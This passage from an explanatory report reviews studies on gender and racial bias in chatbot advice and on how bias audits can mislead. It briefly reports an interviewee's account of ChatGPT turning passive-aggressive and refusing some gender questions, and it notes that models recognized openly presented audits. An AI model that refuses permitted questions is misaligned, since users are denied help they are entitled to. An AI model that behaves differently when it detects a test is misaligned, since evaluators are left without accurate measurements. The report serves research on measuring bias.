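If biased text can teach stereotypes, other text might weaken them. In *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025), Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues tested this on 1,247 Americans, who each read ten short exchanges in the style of social media. A control group read only exchanges about subjects such as pets and travel. For the other participants, five of the ten exchanges contained a stereotype about women, followed by either a noncommittal reply or one of two kinds of counterargument written by ChatGPT. One kind gave facts, such as answering a claim that women are bad at science by saying that they earn about half of science and engineering bachelor's degrees. The other pointed out that anyone can have the stereotyped trait.

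Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. In one round, women's names share a key with family words and men's names share a key with career words. In another round, the pairing is reversed. The score is roughly:

D = (average time with the reversed pairing − average time with the stereotyped pairing) ÷ standard deviation of the times

Someone who took 900 milliseconds per word with the reversed pairing and 750 with the stereotyped one, with a standard deviation of 300, would score 0.5. In the control group, women averaged 0.55 and men 0.42.

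Readers rated the counterarguments 63 to 64 out of 100 for effectiveness, but the four groups' average test scores didn't differ significantly. The results didn't clearly show that the counterarguments helped or that reading five unanswered stereotypes did harm.

The factual replies seemed to affect some subgroups in opposite ways. People over 35 showed less bias than the control group (p = 0.01), while women aged 35 or under showed more (p = 0.09). Kiritchenko and colleagues treat p values below 0.1 as significant, although the usual threshold is 0.05. With two kinds of reply and eight overlapping age and gender groups, there were 16 comparisons with the control group, and one or two would be expected to fall below 0.1 by chance.

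The study gives reason not to judge a remedy by whether people like it. It is weaker evidence that chatbot bias is harmless, because five blunt insults may make readers wary in a way that a slightly lower salary figure wouldn't.

### What users notice

An answer can harm people even if they don't act on it. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues interviewed nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men about stories that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in February 2024. In the stories, a man, a woman, a non-binary person or just "a person" did something ordinary, such as buying a car.

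The non-binary and transgender participants objected most. One said a story sounded "condescending", and another found it "depersonalizing" because it turned the character into "an object of struggle". Women disliked female characters who were emotional or hesitant. Men also saw some stereotypes but generally found the stories less problematic, and none called them offensive.

Some participants also described their own chats. One said ChatGPT kept replacing their androgynous name with women's names. Another said its tone became passive-aggressive after it came up that they were non-binary, and that it refused to answer some questions about gender. These recollections illustrate how representational harm can feel to the person reading the answer, but they can't establish how often this happens or whether gender was the cause.

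Participants trusted ChatGPT less after the interviews. Gaba and colleagues don't claim that the stories caused this, because an hour of discussing bias or a wish to please the interviewer could have had the same effect.

In the career-plan experiment, by contrast, none of the 42 students who used the biased model reported anything unusual. They even rated its influence on their career suggestions slightly lower than users of the neutral model did (3.50 against 3.71 out of 5). Bias was much easier for the interviewees to notice because the interviewer asked them about gender and, for one prompt, showed them all four versions of the story, while each student worked on only one biography.

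Ordinary users are in the same position as the students. Born and colleagues point out that a job candidate can't see the advice that an otherwise identical candidate got, while an employer can compare what it offers women and men. Most of the interviewees said they recognized bias because they knew the subject, but people often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know.

### Whether people follow biased advice

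People may follow advice even when they notice it is poor. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, tested this with race rather than gender. Across 1,526 scenarios, 528 people chose three of five job candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. All the names were typically male, and the researchers invented the AI's recommendations.

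Without AI, participants filling high-status jobs chose more White than non-White candidates 49 percent of the time. This rose to 90 percent when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, favoring White candidates about 74 percent of the time, participants favored them 75 percent of the time.

Even participants who called the recommendations poor often followed them. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percent less likely to favor White candidates than they had been without AI. Scores on an implicit association test about race and status didn't help predict who would be swayed, which is a reason to be cautious about such scores, including those in the study of counterarguments.

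This is the strongest evidence that biased output changes choices, but the task made it easy to follow the AI. The qualified candidates were almost interchangeable, participants had four minutes, and they had to pick more candidates from one racial group than from the other. They also lost nothing by following the AI, whereas a woman negotiating her own salary has more at stake and can look up what others earn. But she may have no firm figure in mind, which probably makes her easier to sway.

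#### The missing trial

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would give people salary, career or health advice that differs by gender and record what they do. Born and colleagues didn't study how users respond to the lower salary figures, but they cite decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation affect the outcome. This research makes an effect plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

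The effect on pay would be roughly:

change in pay = difference in advice × share of it the user adopts × share of that the employer grants

Suppose a model suggests that a woman ask for $2,408 less than a man, the average gap Born and colleagues found with open-ended questions. If she lowers her request by half that amount, and the employer's offer falls by half as much as her request, she loses about $600 a year. Both fractions are invented, and no study of chatbots has measured either. She would lose nothing if she ignored the suggestion or the employer had a fixed pay scale.

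The models also gave men wider salary ranges to negotiate within, by $2,961 on average. The effect on pay is even harder to predict, because a wider range could encourage a man to aim higher or to settle for less.

Adoption probably varies by subject. Of the 25 people Gaba and colleagues interviewed, 17 were reluctant to recommend ChatGPT to help a doctor with a diagnosis. But that was in 2024, and what people say they would do poorly predicts what they do when they are ill and can't get an appointment.

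### Repeated use

All these experiments measured people in a single session, so they can't show what months of use would do. The effect might grow if each answer reinforces the last. Liu and colleagues describe a "saying-is-believing" effect, in which people who argue for a position they don't hold come to agree with it. A manager who accepts slanted phrases in every performance review might gradually adopt the view they imply.

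The effect might also fade. Researchers required participants to use the assistant for at least three prompts in the career-plan study and eight views of suggestions in the hiring study. Outside a study, people can ignore a tool they find unhelpful. They may also grow more cautious with experience, as one of Gaba and colleagues' interviewees did after catching ChatGPT in mistakes. But this caution may not protect against bias, since a slightly low salary figure doesn't look like a mistake.

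A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. If each biased answer shifts a belief by the same amount, and a fixed share of the total shift fades before the next one, the belief levels off at:

long-run shift = shift per answer ÷ share that fades between answers

If each biased answer shifts a user's belief by 1 point and 95 percent of the accumulated shift fades before the next answer, the total never gets much above 1 point. If only 5 percent fades, the total approaches 20 points. Nobody has measured how much of the shift fades between chatbot answers.

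The effect of biased answers therefore depends heavily on how often a user sees them. At the rate OpenAI measured for name-based stereotyping, a typical user would go years between stereotyped answers, and most of the effect of one would probably fade before the next. The effect could more plausibly build up in someone who writes the same kind of text every day with a tool that slants it each time.

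A single decision based on a chatbot's advice can also have lasting effects, even without further exposure to such advice. If a woman accepted $2,408 less than a man in her first year and both then got 3 percent annual raises, she would have earned about $115,000 less than him after 30 years.

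## Which harms can be measured, and how well

Researchers can measure a gap in salary advice fairly well, because both the advice and the possible loss are in dollars. They can also check medical answers against what doctors would advise. Stereotypes are harder to measure because someone has to decide what counts as one, and lasting changes in belief are the hardest. Most tests measure the chatbot's answers rather than the later harm to people.

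| Harm | What researchers count | What stands between the count and the harm | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped content | Pairs of answers that fit a stereotype | Whether readers notice it, mind it or absorb it | Chance differences; graders that flag trivial ones |
| Lower-quality answers | Accuracy, completeness, working code | Whether the user needed what was missing | Scores near the top of the scale; errors that cancel in an average |
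| Worse financial or career advice | Dollars suggested, jobs or benefits named | Whether the user follows it and the employer agrees | Demanding a bare number; using one wording |
| Worse health advice | Agreement with doctors on what to do | Whether the patient acts on it | Too few serious cases in the test |
| Less professional drafts | Length, word length, reading level, formality | Whether the user edits the draft and how the recipient judges it | Treating long words as good writing |
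| Lasting effects on beliefs | Questionnaires and tasks after exposure | Months of other influences | A single short session |

For drafted letters, it isn't clear whether longer or shorter is worse. Van Koevering and Field counted words partly because earlier research had linked length to writing quality, but a manager with 200 applications to read may prefer the shorter letter. To settle this, employers would have to rate the letters without knowing which request produced them.

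Tests of health advice can measure errors well and still reveal little about gender. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health tool that OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. They gave it 60 cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's sex, race and circumstances. In clear emergencies, 33 of 64 answers told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department.

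The patient's sex had no significant effect, but the test was unlikely to detect one. All 64 answers concerned either a severe asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The results for race were similarly sparse and were compatible with anything from 8 percentage points fewer dangerous delays for Black patients to 14 points more.

How often bad answers harm patients is also uncertain. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical chatbot advice, people trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice, from a baseline of about five. If patients can often spot bad advice, they will avoid some of the harm. But Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that patients act on chatbot advice whatever its quality.

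### Which stereotypes people find harmful

Researchers often decide for themselves which associations are stereotypes, and the public doesn't always agree. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects are stereotypically linked to women or men. Only 13 objects, including handbags and trucks, were judged stereotypical by more than half of those asked. Nobody linked the keyboard to either sex, though earlier research had used it as an example of a male stereotype.

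Participants rated the stereotype linking women with ovens among the most harmful, and the one linking women with hair dryers among the least harmful.

The researchers then asked 100 people how harmful they would find various mistakes by a photo search, such as returning pictures of women, but no oven, for the search "oven". On a scale from 0 to 9, women rated mistakes that matched a stereotype 1.06 points more harmful than neutral ones. Men's ratings differed by 0.18 points, which could be chance. In another study of 300 people, men objected more than women did when the search associated items such as lipstick with men.

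Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that the men's discomfort in that last result may come from anxiety about masculinity or hostility toward transgender people, and they argue that developers shouldn't give it full weight. So even when a good survey asks people what harms them, someone still has to make a moral judgment about which complaints count.

Another 600 people saw search results with such mistakes and then answered questions and labeled photos. Their beliefs, attitudes and behavior didn't change significantly. The researchers think any such effects are too slow and diffuse to detect without long-term studies. All of this research was on image search, so chatbot users may react differently.

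Tests can be inconsistent about whether a difference in responses is good or bad. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* points out that at least one test of speech models rewards models for tailoring answers to the speaker's gender without being asked, while others penalize similar behavior as stereotyping.

### Artificial and realistic tests

Many bias tests use questions that hardly any user would ask. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) call these "trick tests" in *Bias in Language Models* and check whether they predict bias in realistic tasks. In one trick test, the model had to say whom the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The realistic tasks were writing a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a profile of an imaginary software user, and a reading exercise for people learning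 English.

The researchers scored both kinds of test on three measures. For the realistic tasks, the measure of stereotyping was:

stereotype score = average over 40 jobs of (share of texts about the sex that dominates the job − share about the other sex)

The other two measures were how far the texts were from an even split and how far they leaned toward men overall. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on every trick test, but in only two of the nine realistic comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a model that does well on bedtime stories may not do well on reading exercises.

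The study covered only job stereotypes, in seven models that are now outdated. *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* (2025) supports its finding with a more controlled test, in which researchers trained speech models to be stereotyped, counter-stereotyped or neutral. Biases that appeared in multiple-choice answers often vanished or reversed in long ones. This is a reason not to rely on BBQ, the multiple-choice test in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, as a guide to what users see.

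A forced choice can exaggerate a model's small leanings. If a model gives "he" a 60 percent chance and "she" 40 percent, and must pick the more likely word, it will pick "he" every time. Gao and Kreiss (2025) found in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* that forced choices tend to amplify bias, and that models' answers about gender changed when the prompt made the purpose of the test more obvious.

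Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that models nearly always recognized an openly presented audit. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's name changed, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference. The test did detect differences of known size that they had planted, which makes the null result more convincing. Being listed first helped an applicant as much as any demographic effect did. These decisions were about people other than the user, so the result doesn't show how chatbots treat their own users.

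The wording of a question also affects the results. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight models about 200 stereotypes in five equivalent ways, and the models' choices changed in 17.1 percent of cases. Some of that was chance, since three identical requests gave 6.3 percent instability, compared with 10.5 percent for three different wordings. Spreading the same number of requests over many wordings and tasks cut the average error from 10.6 points to 1.9.

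### How often answers change when nothing changes

Some researchers report a flip rate, the share of answers that change when the gender in the request changes. Interpreting it requires knowing how often answers change when the same request is repeated, which Young and Matthews (2026) call the noise floor in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They cite a study of a clinical AI agent that changed its decision in 2.2 percent of identical reruns about intensive care, but in 17.9 percent of those about caution with controlled drugs. A gender flip rate of 10 percent would therefore suggest bias in the intensive care decisions but not in those about controlled drugs.

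Young and Matthews had 17 models play a physician treating patients in pain. They varied the patient's race and sex and compared each of the other groups with White men. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

They also calculated which differences their results could rule out, which many studies don't do. On cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were reliably within a quarter point on a 0–10 scale. For decisions about strong opioids, their smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. A finding of "no significant difference" was therefore good evidence of equal treatment for pain ratings but weak evidence for opioid decisions.

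Rewriting a case to change the patient's gender can also change the medical facts by accident. Gourabathina and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis on only cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after the rewrite. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points across changes of gender and tone, so altered facts probably don't explain the whole drop.

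### When the grader sees more than people do

GPT-4o's ratings matched people's ratings well for harmful gender stereotypes, but much less well for style. When Eloundou and colleagues asked which of two answers used simpler language, GPT-4o and the average person chose the same one only 58 percent of the time. In one pair, both answers corrected the sentence "I are to finish this". GPT-4o rated the first as simpler with complete certainty, while people leaned slightly toward the second.

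This affects the finding that women's names got simpler language in 52.1 percent of pairs. If the disagreements had nothing to do with gender, people would find the woman's answer simpler in about:

0.521 × 0.58 + 0.479 × 0.42 ≈ 0.503

That is 50.3 percent, a much smaller difference. The estimate is rough because the 58 percent comes from a small sample, but the OpenAI researchers also expect human ratings to be closer to 50 percent.

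Grading errors that affect both genders equally cancel out in measures such as the net stereotype rate, but *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that errors that differ between the groups don't. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), typos and informal spelling caused graders to see bias in neutral answers more often than to miss real bias. If a chatbot wrote more casually to one gender, such a grader might mistake the casual style for a stereotype and so make more errors for that gender. The typos were artificial, however, so ordinary casual writing may not have this effect.

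### How many answers a test needs

We can estimate the size of test needed by treating each pair of answers as the toss of a coin that is fair when gender makes no difference. With the same targets as for the emoji test (an 80 percent chance of detection at the 5 percent threshold), the number of pairs is about:

pairs needed = 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ (share − 0.5)²

| Share of pairs in which the woman's answer has the feature | Pairs needed |
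|---|---|
| 70% | 50 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52.1% (simpler language in OpenAI's study) | 4,400 |
| 50.3% (more positive and encouraging in OpenAI's study) | 218,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many pairs. OpenAI was able to detect the 50.3 percent share with 100,000 requests, probably because its researchers reduced the noise by generating two answers per gender for each request and counting ties as half.

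An audit with 30 prompts could reliably detect a feature only if it appeared in the woman's answer about three quarters of the time. It would miss nearly every difference in this report that researchers found with thousands of answers. A result of no difference from such a small audit is therefore no reassurance, and any large gap it finds is probably an overestimate.

With fewer than six pairs, a result can't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level even if every pair differs in the same direction, because five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16. A screenshot usually shows one pair, and people share the striking ones. If 10,000 people try the same swap and one pair in a thousand looks sexist by chance, about ten people will have a convincing screenshot of a bias that doesn't exist. A screenshot can still prove that a chatbot is capable of a certain answer, which matters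 if the answer is dangerous.

Salary gaps are easier to detect. For gaps the size of those in the Harvard and MIT study, a test would need about 50 to 800 answers per gender, depending on the model.

#### Repeating the same prompts

Running a few prompts many times helps less than it seems to, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. A standard correction is:

effective number of pairs = total pairs ÷ [1 + (runs per prompt − 1) × *r*]

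Here *r* is how strongly results from the same prompt are correlated. With 50 prompts, 100 runs each and an *r* of 0.1 (an invented figure), 5,000 pairs give about as much information as 460 independent pairs. More runs of the same 50 prompts could never raise that number above 500. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem in about 2 billion data points by averaging each entity's scores before testing for significant differences.

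Very large tests can also make trivial differences look important. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* audited 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated female patients' outlook 0.043 points better on a five-point scale. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but too small for a dentist or patient to notice.

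### What outside researchers can't see

Most outside researchers test models through an API, which lets software send requests directly to the model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions through the APIs and the web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs. On a sample of BBQ questions, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 percent against 91.5) but lower in the web version (90.8 against 93.9).

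The researchers couldn't make the API behave like the apps. Adding publicly circulated versions of the apps' hidden instructions barely changed the average gap in accuracy, and adjusting the models' settings didn't close it. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the app and the API were running the same version of a model. Their study didn't compare answers to women and men, so it doesn't show whether gender gaps are larger or smaller in the apps than in the API.

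Outside researchers may also underestimate bias that depends on a chatbot's memory. In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4o mini gave stereotyped answers about twice as often when it got the user's name from ChatGPT's memory as when it got the name from custom instructions. According to Eloundou and colleagues, outsiders could imitate custom instructions through the API but couldn't imitate memory perfectly. An outside team using custom instructions could therefore have found only about half the bias that affected users whose names were stored in memory.

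Testing the apps directly avoids some of these problems, but it is slow and may break the companies' terms of service. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 requests every three hours. At that pace, comparing 4,400 pairs would take about a week and comparing 218,000 would take about a year, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model. They also used new accounts with memory turned off, so their test didn't show how a chatbot responds to someone who has used it for months.

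Outside researchers rely on public chat collections, which may not include many of the private questions about health, money and relationships where a biased answer could do the most damage. OpenAI had a model grade its private chats, so a company could run an outside team's test the same way and return only the results.

Researchers could check whether a stored name or past conversation changes later advice if they had permission to automate tests and accounts whose memory they could fill in themselves. If they could also switch the hidden instructions, web search and memory on and off separately, they could find out which of these causes a gap. They would still need to compare the results with those from the public app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues point to audits of social media platforms, which found that the data companies give researchers may not match what users see.
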